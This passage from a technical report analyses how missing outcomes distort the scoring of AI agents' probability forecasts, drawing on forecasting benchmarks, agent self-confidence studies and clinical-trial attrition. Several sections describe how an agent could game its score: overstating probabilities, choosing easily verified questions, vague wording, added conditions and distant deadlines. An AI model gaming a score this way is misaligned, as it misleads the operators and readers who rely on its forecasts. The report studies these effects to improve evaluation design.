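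So the resolved-only score is a sound test of forecasts that answer the question "If this prediction resolves, will the event have happened?" Most readers want to know whether the event will happen, regardless of whether the prediction resolves. A supplier preparing for a merger between two customers needs the 60% figure, because the merger will affect its business even if a script never finds the press release.

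The condition in the football bet is public, and both sides agreed to it. The earlier forecast about a Senate vote includes its condition, that the House passes the bill first, in the question. But whether a prediction resolves depends on scripts and judges that readers rarely see. An operator could ask the agent for both the chance of the event and its chance given that the prediction resolves. Resolved outcomes can test only the second number, but a large gap between the two would show that the agent expects the chance of resolution to depend on whether the event happens.

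### Choosing what to predict

An agent that picks its own questions can improve its score without forecasting any better, even if every prediction resolves, by choosing easier ones. The best expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that proper scoring rules ignore which questions a forecaster chose to answer. When some predictions never resolve, an agent can also benefit from choosing questions that are likely to stay unresolved if its prediction is wrong.

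It can favour topics where success is easier to verify than failure. Suppose every event has a 60% chance of happening, and 90% of true predictions resolve:

| False predictions that resolve | Best probability to state | Best expected score on resolved predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 40% | 77% | 0.176 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.064 |
| None | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, an agent that knows nothing about any particular event can get a perfect score by saying 100% every time. If failures are easier to verify, as with forecasts that a ceasefire will hold, the agent may gain nothing. If 40% of true predictions and 90% of false ones resolve, the best answer is 40% and the best expected score is still 0.24. An agent that chose its questions by score would therefore forecast mergers rather than ceasefires.

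Vague wording can have the same effect. If an agent predicts that a drug will "show strong promise", a judge will count a regulator's approval as a success but may rule a mediocre trial ambiguous. The agent can also add a condition that tends to fail when the predicted event doesn't happen, for example "If the talks stay on track, the two countries will sign a treaty by June." Say there is a 60% chance that they sign, a 35% chance that the talks collapse, and a 5% chance that the talks stay on track without producing a treaty. The correct conditional forecast is 60/65, or 92%, but a reader who overlooks the condition will think a treaty is much more likely than it is.

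Distant deadlines create the strongest incentive to overstate probabilities. If an event can't be ruled out before its deadline, a prediction is scored early only if the event happens. Until the deadline, the agent therefore gets its best score by forecasting 100%, however unlikely the event is. In the earlier example of 200 one-year forecasts at 30%, half weren't yet due when the operator scored the record. If the agent had forecast 100% for that half, its published Brier score would have improved from 0.249 to 0.181. Once all 200 forecasts were due, its score would have been 0.455, compared with 0.210 for the honest 30% forecasts.

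The Metaculus forecasts described earlier were too high for events that could come true early, which is some evidence that people respond to this kind of incentive. The site awards reputation points soon after an outcome is known, so forecasters who prefer early rewards gain by overstating the probability of such events. Hoga and Lehmann still found the pattern among 202 forecasters after comparing each person's forecasts for these events with their forecasts for events on fixed dates, and balancing the two groups by topic. But nobody can observe what the forecasters believed, so the motive is an inference.

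### Deliberate gaming and unintended drift

To game the score, an agent has to know how the operator calculates it, have some idea of which outcomes will be missing, and care more about its score than about informing the reader. But an agent can give the same distorted forecasts without meeting any of these conditions.

An agent can learn to make the same forecasts as a cheating agent by trying to correct itself from its own record. Suppose it says 60% for events that happen 60% of the time, but 77% of the resolved ones came true. It concludes that it is underconfident and starts saying 77%. Its record now looks perfectly calibrated, so it stops adjusting. An agent that reviews its scores by topic might likewise make more forecasts about mergers and fewer about ceasefires, because it seems to be better at forecasting mergers.

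A researcher could look for deliberate gaming by asking an agent the same questions twice, telling it once that the operator will find out every outcome and once that unresolved predictions won't count. An agent gaming the score should give different probabilities each time, while one that has drifted should give roughly the same inflated probabilities.

Training can also cause drift. In reinforcement learning, researchers have a model answer each question several times, score the answers against the outcome, and adjust the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Questions without an outcome can't be scored, so they don't contribute to training. If true predictions resolve more often than false ones with similar evidence, training pushes the model toward the frequency of true predictions among resolved questions, which is $q^*$ rather than $q$.

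Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, studied a closely related distortion. A common training method called GRPO divides each answer's reward by the spread of rewards within its group. The size of the spread can depend on which outcome occurred, so some outcomes end up counting for more than others. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, the model's target changes from the true probability $q(k)$ of each outcome $k$ to

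$$\tilde q(k)\propto\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards when $k$ occurs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Selective resolution changes the target in a similar way, except that it multiplies $q(k)$ by the share of questions with outcome $k$ that resolve.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, dividing by the spread made the probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss this. The result is evidence that unequal weights can distort a trained forecaster, but the experiments didn't vary which questions resolved, so they didn't test whether missing outcomes have the same effect.

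### Training on resolved questions

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched for news and made forecasts on several dates before each event resolved, which gave 3,965 training tasks. On later Polymarket events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the errors over every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. The researchers also prove that a model gets the highest expected reward by reporting the true probabilities, but their proof averages reward only over resolved questions. If resolution depended on the outcome, the best forecasts for those questions wouldn't be the best ones for all questions.

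*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained a model on 7,076 news questions and tested it on another 965. Using the Brier score as the training reward improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. A separate resolver decided the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, so it could not favour the model. All the questions had horizons of 7 to 90 days, which also avoided the problem of distant deadlines.

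In describing their data, the researchers don't say how many ambiguous questions they excluded. They do report that at most 0.27% of the answers from any version of the model lacked a readable probability. During training, an unreadable answer got a reward at least as low as that of the worst valid forecast, so the model couldn't gain by refusing to answer. Ye and colleagues also penalise badly formatted answers.

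Both studies therefore guard against missing forecasts but not missing outcomes. Neither study measures how often the events in excluded questions happened, so there is no basis for saying either model learned biased probabilities. But the usual test on held-out questions wouldn't reveal such a bias. The news researchers applied the same exclusion to their training and test questions, so a model that had learned the frequency among resolvable questions would look well calibrated on the test. They could check for the bias by having people investigate a random sample of the ambiguous questions and comparing the model's forecasts with what happened.

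### Public logs that nobody can rewrite

Foresight Arena, the forecasting benchmark Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, prevents agents from altering or deleting old forecasts. Each round has about seven yes-or-no markets from Polymarket. Before a deadline, an agent publishes a digital fingerprint of its forecasts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts, and a program checks that they match the fingerprint. The program later reads the outcomes from the system Polymarket uses to settle its markets.

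The benchmark also removes much of the agent's freedom to choose its questions. Every agent gets the same markets, selected for high trading volume and rising interest, so none of them can write vague questions or look for one-sided topics. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that agents can't selectively report the resulting record. But the program doesn't score unresolved markets, so the score can still be selective even though the log is permanent. If a round includes markets with distant deadlines, scoring the round early would again favour events that have already happened.

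Foresight Arena also reports an Alpha Score, which is the Brier score of the market's prices minus the agent's Brier score. This doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the agent's forecast has no effect on the market's Brier score. In the running example, if the market price is 60% and the agent says 77%, the agent appears to beat the market by 0.029 on resolved predictions but loses to it by 0.029 over all predictions.

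Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved predictions, so this effect could look like skill on a benchmark of that size. In practice, almost all heavily traded markets probably resolve, which would make the effect much smaller. The leaderboard in their paper comes from a simulation that uses model names as placeholders, so it is not evidence about real agents.

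The log does preserve the unresolved forecasts, so anyone can count them and look for their outcomes later.

### Weighting by a known chance of resolution

An operator can restore the incentive to be honest by giving every prediction a known chance of being scored. The idea comes from decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several possible actions and a decision-maker then chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B.

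The expert can earn only by correcting the forecast for A, and the market for A is void if the manager hires B. So the expert has a reason to push B's forecast below 70%, which gets A hired even though B is the better choice.

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose at random, with known probabilities that can strongly favour the better candidate. The expert's score for the chosen developer is then divided by the probability of that choice. If the manager hires A with probability 0.1, a score for A is multiplied by ten. The two factors cancel on average (0.1 × 10 = 1), whatever the probability, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision.

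The operator could investigate a random third of the unresolved predictions and count each one three times. In the running example, the operator would check ten of the 30 and find two true and eight false on average. Counting these three times adds 6 true and 24 false to the 54 true and 16 false that resolved on their own, making 60 true and 40 false. Every forecast now has the same expected weight whether it comes true or not, so an agent that believes a prediction is 60% likely does best by saying 60%.

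The earlier method of weighting forecasts by how long they had been under observation required an analyst to estimate the chance that each outcome was known. Here the operator sets that chance, so no one has to estimate it. Random checks are also less burdensome than random decisions, because the operator only has to spend time looking up outcomes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that a decision-maker who uses random decisions must sometimes take an action that the forecasts suggest is worse.

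However, the score becomes erratic when the chance of checking a prediction is very low. If the operator checks one unresolved prediction in 30, each one it checks counts 30 times. A single failed forecast at 80% then adds 0.64 × 30 = 19.2 to the total error, which worsens the average score over 100 predictions by 0.19. Chen and colleagues also assume that forecasters care only about their average score. An agent competing for first place in a ranking might still exaggerate. Weighting also doesn't stop an agent from choosing easy questions, so the operator would still need to give competing agents the same questions.

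Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method of this kind can make honesty the single best choice if some actions have no chance of being taken. The same problem arises for predictions whose outcomes nobody can ever observe. The operator can't weight them without dividing by zero, and the agent can state any probability for them without affecting its score.

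## What happens when agents predict their own success and some runs never finish?

When an agent predicts its own success, the outcome has to come from its own run, which may stop early because the agent is doing badly. The runs without an outcome are then likely to include many that were failing. This problem doesn't arise when an agent forecasts something like a merger, because it has no influence over whether anyone learns the outcome.

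### How a run ends without a result

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, ran an agent using Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on four sets of tasks and recorded why each run ended. At every step, the agent wrote its reasoning, one action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence explaining the confidence. The confidence is meant to be the probability that the agent will solve the task from its current position, so it should rise after a useful discovery and fall after a mistake.

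A run normally ends when the agent finishes and the benchmark marks the result as a success or a failure. But a run can also end before the agent finishes, because a tool crashes or the agent reaches the step limit, which the researchers fixed in advance for each benchmark (30 steps for WebShop, a simulated online shop). If the agent's output doesn't follow the required format, the program running the agent can't read the next action, and it ends the run with a parse error after two failed attempts at repair.

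| Benchmark | Runs | Finished with a result | Hit the step limit | Parse error | Tool or environment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 | 13 | 0 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 278 | 201 | 1 | 0 | 76 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 500 | 163 | 145 | 192 | 0 |

Only a third of the WebShop runs produced a result. In this setup, output without a stated probability also counts as malformed, so a run can end just because the agent keeps leaving the probability out. The record of that run then lacks both the forecast and the outcome.

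### A score for unfinished runs

Raghu and colleagues score the confidence at every step. If a finished run has $T$ steps, $F_t$ is the confidence at step $t$, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\left[y\log F_t+(1-y)\log(1-F_t)\right],\qquad w_t=\frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the early steps, when a person still has time to intervene. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. An agent that predicts a 50% chance of success at every step scores −0.693 whatever the outcome.

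A run that hits the step limit has no $y$. Let $q$ be the probability that it would have succeeded if the agent had been able to carry on from that point. The exact version of the score puts $q$ in place of $y$:

$$S_{\text{stopped}}=\sum_{t}w_t\left[q\log F_t+(1-q)\log(1-F_t)\right]$$

Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent still gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of success at each step, even when some runs are stopped before they finish. The proof requires that stopping a run provides no information about success beyond what the run has already shown. A fixed limit plausibly meets this condition, but a monitor that halts runs because they look hopeless does not.

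Usually nobody knows $q$, so the simplified version sets it to zero. Each step of a stopped run then scores $\log(1-F_t)$, as if the run had failed, which is equivalent to counting every expired prediction as false. An agent therefore does best by stating the probability that it will finish within the limit and succeed, rather than its higher probability of succeeding eventually.

### Why adding failures improved the score

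For the main WebShop result, Raghu and colleagues set aside the 192 parse errors, which left 163 finished runs and 145 stopped ones. The stopped runs averaged 30.0 steps, which was the limit, and the finished runs averaged 9.9. Yet the agent's average confidence differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the two groups.

Scoring only the finished runs made the agent look worse. The score was −0.816 for those runs alone and −0.657 with the stopped runs counted as failures, an improvement of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188).

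This happened because the confidence being scored averaged only 38%. The published scores imply that 118 of the 163 finished runs (72%) succeeded, so 38% was much too low for them. But 38% is a fairly good forecast for a run counted as a failure. It scores log(0.62), or about −0.48, which is better than the finished runs' average and so raises the overall average.

If an agent states the same confidence in every run, the turning point is 50%. Below that, adding failures improves its score, and above it, adding failures makes the score worse. The following figures apply this to the 163 finished and 145 stopped runs:

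| Confidence in every run | Score, finished runs only | Score, stopped runs added as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 72% | −0.59 | −0.92 |
| 90% | −0.71 | −1.46 |

An experiment on StrategyQA shows the other side of the turning point. The agent was highly confident, and 84% of its finished runs succeeded. When Raghu and colleagues hid the outcomes of three-quarters of these runs and scored them as failures, the average score fell by 0.675.

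### Where the low confidence came from

The 38% is a rescaled version of the agent's stated confidence. Before scoring, Raghu and colleagues fitted a curve from stated confidence to actual success on half of the runs, then used it to adjust the other half. The result depends on which runs count as successes when the curve is fitted.

They appear to have counted the stopped runs as failures at this stage too. The 118 successes are 72% of the finished runs but 38% of all 308 runs, and the rescaled confidence also ended up at 38%. The scores of their reference forecast, which gives every run the same probability, also match a forecast of 118/308. On HotpotQA, the reference forecast works out to 45%, which is also the success rate when stopped runs count as failures.

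If so, the improvement on WebShop is close to circular. The rescaling fitted the confidence to data that counted stopped runs as failures, and the confidence then scored better on that data than on the finished runs alone. Had the rescaling used only finished runs, the confidence would have averaged about 72%. Adding the stopped runs would then have lowered the score from roughly −0.59 to −0.92, so excluding them would have made the agent look better.

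The agent's own confidence may well have been even higher. On Tau2-Bench it mostly reported 90%, 95% or 100%, although only 44% of its finished runs succeeded, and the rescaling turned those three values into 33%, 34% and 47%. The unscaled confidence scored −6.35, compared with −0.68 after rescaling. A logarithmic score penalizes failure at 100% confidence very heavily, giving each such run about −13.8 even when confidence is capped just below 100%.

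Raghu and colleagues also tested four signals calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible next pieces of text, rather than from the agent's statements. Three averaged 38% after rescaling, and adding the stopped runs improved their scores by about 0.16. The fourth averaged 70%, and its score fell from −2.53 to −4.59.

High confidence in runs that count as failures lowers the score, but it doesn't explain a fall of that size. A signal of 70% in every run would have lowered the score only from −0.59 to −0.88. The published scores fit a signal close to 100% in half the runs and 38% in the rest, which suggests the rescaling went wrong in one half. The fall is therefore informative in its direction, but probably not in its size.

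### Three success rates from the same runs

The headline comparison leaves out the 38% of WebShop runs that had parse errors. Raghu and colleagues excluded them because malformed output probably means the agent was struggling, which breaks the condition their proof needs. That is a good reason not to treat these runs like ones that hit a fixed limit, but it is also a reason to expect that dropping them makes the agent look more successful than it was. When the researchers added them as stopped runs, the score rose by about another 0.04, in line with the low rescaled confidence.

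Someone who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes doesn't get them if the agent runs out of steps or writes something the program can't read. Counting those runs as failures gives very different verdicts on a confidence of 38%:

| Runs counted | Successes | Success rate | Calibration gap at 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 finished | 118 | 72% | +34 points |
| 308, including those that hit the limit | 118 | 38% | 0 |
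| All 500 | 118 | 24% | −14 points |

The same confidence can be far too low, exactly right or too high, depending on how stopped runs are handled. If success means buying the right product within 30 steps, a run that hits the limit has failed, so no outcome is missing and the simplified score is correct. The outcome is missing only if the agent was forecasting whether it would eventually succeed. The operator therefore has to choose what the confidence should predict before deciding what to do with stopped runs. The agent had little chance of knowing which of these it was forecasting, because the WebShop prompt specifies a confidence between 0 and 1 but doesn't define it or mention the step limit.

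Researchers can sometimes resume an unfinished agent run to find out how it would have ended. Raghu and colleagues took 100 HotpotQA runs that had stopped at the seven-step limit and resumed each up to ten times. They kept the 87 that produced at least five results. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 58% of the runs that had finished normally. About two-thirds of the stopped runs never succeeded when resumed, but 23% succeeded more than half the time.

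If 24% holds for all 458 stopped runs, the agent would eventually have succeeded in about 50% of the runs that finished or hit the limit. Leaving the stopped runs out gives 58%, which is too high, and counting them as failures gives 45%, which is too low. The simplified score also overrated the rescaled confidence on the 87 runs, at −0.469 compared with −0.574 using the measured success rates.

These resumed runs are better evidence about exclusion than the headline WebShop result, because they show what happened after the step limit, while the WebShop result depends on an assumption about it. Like all the study's results, they come from one model in one set-up. A model that wrote fewer malformed answers, or a higher step limit, could change the WebShop figures completely.

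### How confidence changes during a run

Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents estimated their chances on 100 software repairs, found overconfidence in all three models they tested. The size of it depended heavily on when and how they asked:

| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Estimate before starting | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | Reviewing the finished repair | Reviewing it after a search for bugs |
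|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The falling estimates were mostly not a sign that agents had noticed they were in trouble. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, and it fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception. Halfway through, its estimates ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 64% of the time, up from 49% a quarter of the way through.

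This pattern matters when runs are stopped early, because the last recorded confidence then comes from the middle of the task. If a step limit cut off Claude's repairs three-quarters of the way through, their last estimates would average 17%, and the agent would look underconfident. Reviews of the finished repairs average 61%, 34 points above the actual success rate. An analyst comparing finished and stopped runs should therefore use estimates from the same step of each run.

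Kaddour and colleagues avoid selecting on success by keeping every task in the denominator. Gemini's 22% success rate is 22 successes out of 100 tasks, so a run that crashed without producing a working repair would have to count as a failure. They don't report how often an agent gave no readable estimate.

### What other studies do with failed runs and missing confidence

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and asking the agent to rate its confidence afterwards. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also better at telling successes from failures on customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files.

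The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks and found that measured calibration was clearly better without them. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

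This exclusion is much easier to defend than dropping parse errors. The researchers removed the same 24 tasks for every agent, whether it had passed or failed them, so they didn't single out any agent's failures. Still, real customers also give ambiguous instructions. The figure without the 24 tasks fairly measures the agent on well-specified requests but probably overstates its performance on ambiguous ones.

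Rabanser and colleagues also treat some crashes as part of the test. They deliberately made tools fail with 20% probability and measured how much the agents' success rates fell. A run that breaks down under these conditions lowers the agent's score, whereas Raghu and colleagues' analysis left out the Tau2-Bench runs that ended in tool errors. If tools will also fail in ordinary use, counting the breakdowns gives users a better idea of what to expect.

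When a run has a result but no readable confidence, Hathidara's default of 50% keeps the run in the record. But the untrained model gave a readable confidence in only 8% of its WebShop samples, so nearly all of its forecasts would be the default value. Its confidence ranked successes above failures no better than chance, but this is little evidence of what the model could have predicted if it had answered in the right format.

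After training, the model always gave a readable confidence, and its ranking improved greatly. Part of that gain must come from real answers replacing the default, but formatting can't explain all of it. In a separate experiment with text-based household tasks, rewarding only correct formatting barely improved the model's ranking of early steps, while rewarding accurate confidence did improve it. The average size of the calibration gap in that experiment fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara counts every run that ends without solving the task as a failure, so these figures have no missing outcomes.

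### A research agent that predicted its own results

Some agents predict a score rather than whether they will succeed. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent design algorithms that find recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each version, the agent had to predict a range for its score. Five variants of the set-up kept this step, and Smith ran each one ten times. The score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the variant.

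In four of the five variants, most misses were below the range, so the agent usually expected better results than it got. Its predictions didn't improve during a run, even though most variants made it compare each prediction with the result. The 32% came from the variant without that comparison, which might mean the comparison helps a little, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

The agent didn't attach a probability to its ranges. If it meant them to contain the result half the time, 61% would be slightly cautious, but if it meant 90%, even the best variant was badly overconfident. Either way, the tendency to miss on the low side is evidence of optimism.

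These percentages also cover only versions that received a score. The agent's code had to pass a quick test before the full evaluation, and many attempts never reached it. In the main search that Smith ran before comparing the variants, the program started the agent 500 times but evaluated only about 64 versions. Some of those starts may have been retries of the same idea. But code that fails the quick test hasn't achieved its predicted score, so counting those failures as misses would lower the share of predictions that came true.

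## What do clinical trials do about missing outcomes, and what carries over?

Doctors who run clinical trials face much the same problem as researchers whose agents don't finish their runs. Some patients drop out before anyone knows whether the treatment worked, and they may do so because they are getting worse. Over several decades, trial statisticians have worked out rules for whom to count, who may exclude a patient and what a published report must disclose. Most of these rules would also suit a prediction record, although some of the reasons behind them don't apply there.

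### Attrition bias and intention to treat

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo (a pill with no active ingredient). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so if more patients recover in one group, the treatment is the likely reason.

Dropout can bias a trial's results, an error statisticians call attrition bias. Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug and another 100 take a placebo, and 40 in each group get worse. The drug causes nausea, so 20 of the patients who are getting worse on it leave the trial, and nobody can trace them. Of the 80 patients who remain on the drug, 20 got worse (25%), compared with 40 of 100 on the placebo (40%), so the drug appears to help.

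Under intention to treat, researchers analyse all randomised patients in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* traces the approach to Joseph Bell's 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine. Families could refuse the vaccine, so some children in the vaccine group never received it. Bell still compared the two groups as he had drawn them, because he knew of no way to separate out the unvaccinated children without spoiling the randomness of the selection.

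Intention to treat determines which patients belong in the denominator, but it doesn't provide outcomes for patients nobody can find. The 20 patients who left still belong to the drug group, and someone has to trace them or make an assumption about them before an analysis can include them. *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*, a 2012 review of 235 trials by Akl, Briel and colleagues, makes this point. Researchers described their analysis as intention to treat or a modified version of it in 195 of the trials, and 191 trials had lost some patients, so at least 151 must have used the label while missing some outcomes.

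In the running example, the rule keeps all 100 forecasts in the record, including the 30 without outcomes, but the operator still doesn't know how many of those 30 came true.

### The Anturane trial

In the 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy tested whether Anturane, a drug that affects blood platelets, could prevent deaths among people who had recently had a heart attack. More than 1,500 patients entered the trial, and an early report in 1978 described a 48.5% reduction in cardiac deaths. Temple (2018), who reviewed the trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looks back on it in *Data Quality*.

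The published analysis left out some deaths. The organisers classed a death as "non-analysable" if the patient had been on the treatment for less than seven days or off it for more than seven, because they expected no effect in those periods. They also declared nine other patients "ineligible" after those patients had died. Three turned out not to have been taking their pills. The other six had another illness, had entered too long after their heart attack, or broke the entry rules in some other way. Eight of the nine were in the Anturane group.

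| Cardiac deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As presented to the FDA | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| With the nine "ineligible" patients restored | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| With the non-analysable deaths restored as well | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

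Restoring the nine patients cuts Anturane's apparent advantage from 31% fewer deaths to 19% fewer, and also restoring the non-analysable deaths changes it only to 21%. Most of the bias therefore came from excluding the nine patients. The seven-day rule caused little bias, even though it removed more than 30 deaths, because it removed them from both groups in similar proportions.

Temple calls those removals "ridiculous", but the stated reasons may well have been true, and some of the patients really hadn't taken the drug. The organisers' mistake was to rule on these patients' eligibility after they had died, and Temple couldn't establish whether the people deciding knew who was on Anturane. A judge makes the same mistake by rereading a prediction's wording only after the prediction has failed.

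The most striking claim concerned sudden deaths in the first six months, of which the company counted 24 on placebo and 6 on Anturane. Temple audited about half of all the deaths and found many whose classification didn't fit the trial's own definitions. Nearly all the errors favoured the drug. For example, two patients each had a second heart attack and died unexpectedly 26 and 20 days later. The company attributed the death on Anturane to the heart attack but classed the death on placebo as sudden. After the audit, the count was 18 on placebo and 11 on Anturane. Temple worked alone and knew which group each patient was in, so this count isn't reliable either, but the audit did show that the original classification couldn't be trusted. The FDA declined to approve the drug in 1980, although its advisory committee had recommended approval.

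Akl and colleagues use a test that would have ruled out these exclusions. Researchers may exclude a patient after randomisation only if the facts that make the patient ineligible were available at the start and the people deciding don't know the patient's group. For a prediction, this means the defect must be visible in the log on the day of the forecast, and the person who rules on it must not know the agent's probability or, ideally, the outcome.

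### Patients who took their placebo

Counting only patients who follow instructions can mislead, though there is a reasonable argument for it, because a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it. The Coronary Drug Project, which enrolled 8,341 men with a previous heart attack in the late 1960s, shows the problem. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, had died, compared with 20.9% on placebo, so the drug seemed to make no difference. But about a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. The investigators wondered whether including those men had hidden a real benefit.

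| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% of pills | Took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

Men who took their clofibrate properly were less likely to die than men who didn't, but the gap was even wider among men taking a placebo. A placebo can hardly have prevented a tenth of them from dying, so the men who took their pills must have differed from the rest in some other way. The clofibrate gap is therefore not good evidence that the drug saves lives. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial explained little of the gap. The James Lind Library reports the same pattern in a later trial of aspirin, where the death rate was 5% among men and women who took their placebo regularly and 22% among those who didn't.

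Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, showed that researchers can remove most of the difference by adjusting for data from visits during the trial, such as blood pressure and the use of other medicines, as well as data recorded at the start. The estimated difference among the men on placebo fell to between −0.7 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The uncertainty is large (one interval runs from −12 to 11 points), so a substantial difference could remain.

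An agent run that follows the required output format, like the WebShop runs without parse errors, is a little like a patient who takes the pills. Murray and Hernán's result suggests that a log of what happened during each run would help more than a description of the task in correcting for the exclusion of malformed runs.

An operator usually knows much less than the trial investigators did. The Coronary Drug Project recorded the deaths of men who didn't take their pills, which is how its investigators discovered the gap. When an operator drops unresolved predictions, nobody has recorded how they turned out, so the operator can't compare them with the resolved ones.

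### How many trial results survive the lost patients

Akl and colleagues studied how often patients lost to follow-up could change a trial's conclusion. They chose trials published in five leading medical journals, mostly between 2005 and 2007, that had found a significant effect on a yes-or-no outcome important to patients, such as death. Among trials that lost patients, the median loss was 6%. In 160 of these trials, the result was significant when the reviewers recalculated it using only the known outcomes. They then repeated the calculation under different assumptions about the missing outcomes.

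In the table, an "event" is a bad outcome. A ratio of 2 means that lost patients had events twice as often as patients in the same group whom the researchers followed.

| Assumption about lost patients | Results no longer significant |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 1 in both groups | 0% |
| Ratio of 1.5 in the treatment group, 1 in the control group | 7% |
| Ratio of 2 in the treatment group, 1 in the control group | 15% |
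| Ratio of 3 in the treatment group, 1 in the control group | 26% |
| Ratio of 5 in the treatment group, 1 in the control group | 33% |
| Every lost patient had an event | 17% |
| Every lost patient in the treatment group had an event, and none in the control group | 58% |

So two-thirds of the results remain significant under every assumption that Akl and colleagues consider plausible, and 42% remain significant in the worst case. They took the ratio of 5 from HIV treatment programmes in Africa, where researchers traced missing patients and found that they had died at five times the rate of the others. Losing significance doesn't mean that a result was wrong. If patients lost from the control groups had done worse than those lost from the treatment groups, the true effects would have been larger than the published ones.

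A 6% loss can matter this much because events are often rare. In the median trial, researchers lost one patient for every four who had an event. In a prediction record, unresolved predictions correspond to lost patients and known misses to events. The running example has 30 unresolved predictions and only 16 known misses. Misses are also 3.5 times as common among the unresolved predictions (24 of 30) as among the resolved ones (16 of 70). That ratio is within the range Akl and colleagues tested, although medical ratios are only a loose guide to forecasting.

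If the ratio is 5 in both groups, fewer than 1% of the results lose significance. The two groups' errors mostly cancel because a trial compares one group with the other. Errors in an agent's measured calibration don't cancel this way, because an operator compares the observed frequency with a stated probability, and missing outcomes distort only the frequency.

More recent trials seem less exposed. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* covers 117 trials published between 2014 and 2018, with a median loss to follow-up of 2%. With a ratio of 3 in the treatment group and 1 in the control group, 16% of the results lost significance, compared with 26% in the earlier review. The two reviews cover different kinds of trials, so better follow-up may not fully explain the difference.

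### Five ways to handle an interrupted outcome

Some problems remain even when researchers keep track of every patient. A patient may switch to another drug halfway through the trial, or die before a test of how far they can walk. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls these interruptions intercurrent events. It is the US edition of an international guideline that regulators and drug companies wrote together through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Researchers who follow it define their target quantity (the "estimand"), including how it treats each kind of interruption, before they choose a method of analysis.

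The guideline distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. If the trial ends before a patient's outcome is known, the outcome is missing. Death is an intercurrent event, and a dead patient's walking distance isn't missing because it doesn't exist. The same distinction applies to a prediction record, where some outcomes are unknown and others are undefined.

The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. It doesn't deal with forecasts, so the two right-hand columns below are this report's addition. They use the earlier examples of a football match that a storm stops in the 80th minute and a shipping route that nobody checked after a script crashed.

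| Strategy | In a trial | The abandoned match | The unchecked route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's actual outcome, whatever happened along the way | Impossible, because there is no final result | Find out whether the route restarted in time |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the interruption had not happened | Estimate who would have won a full match | Find out, since the crash had no effect on the route |
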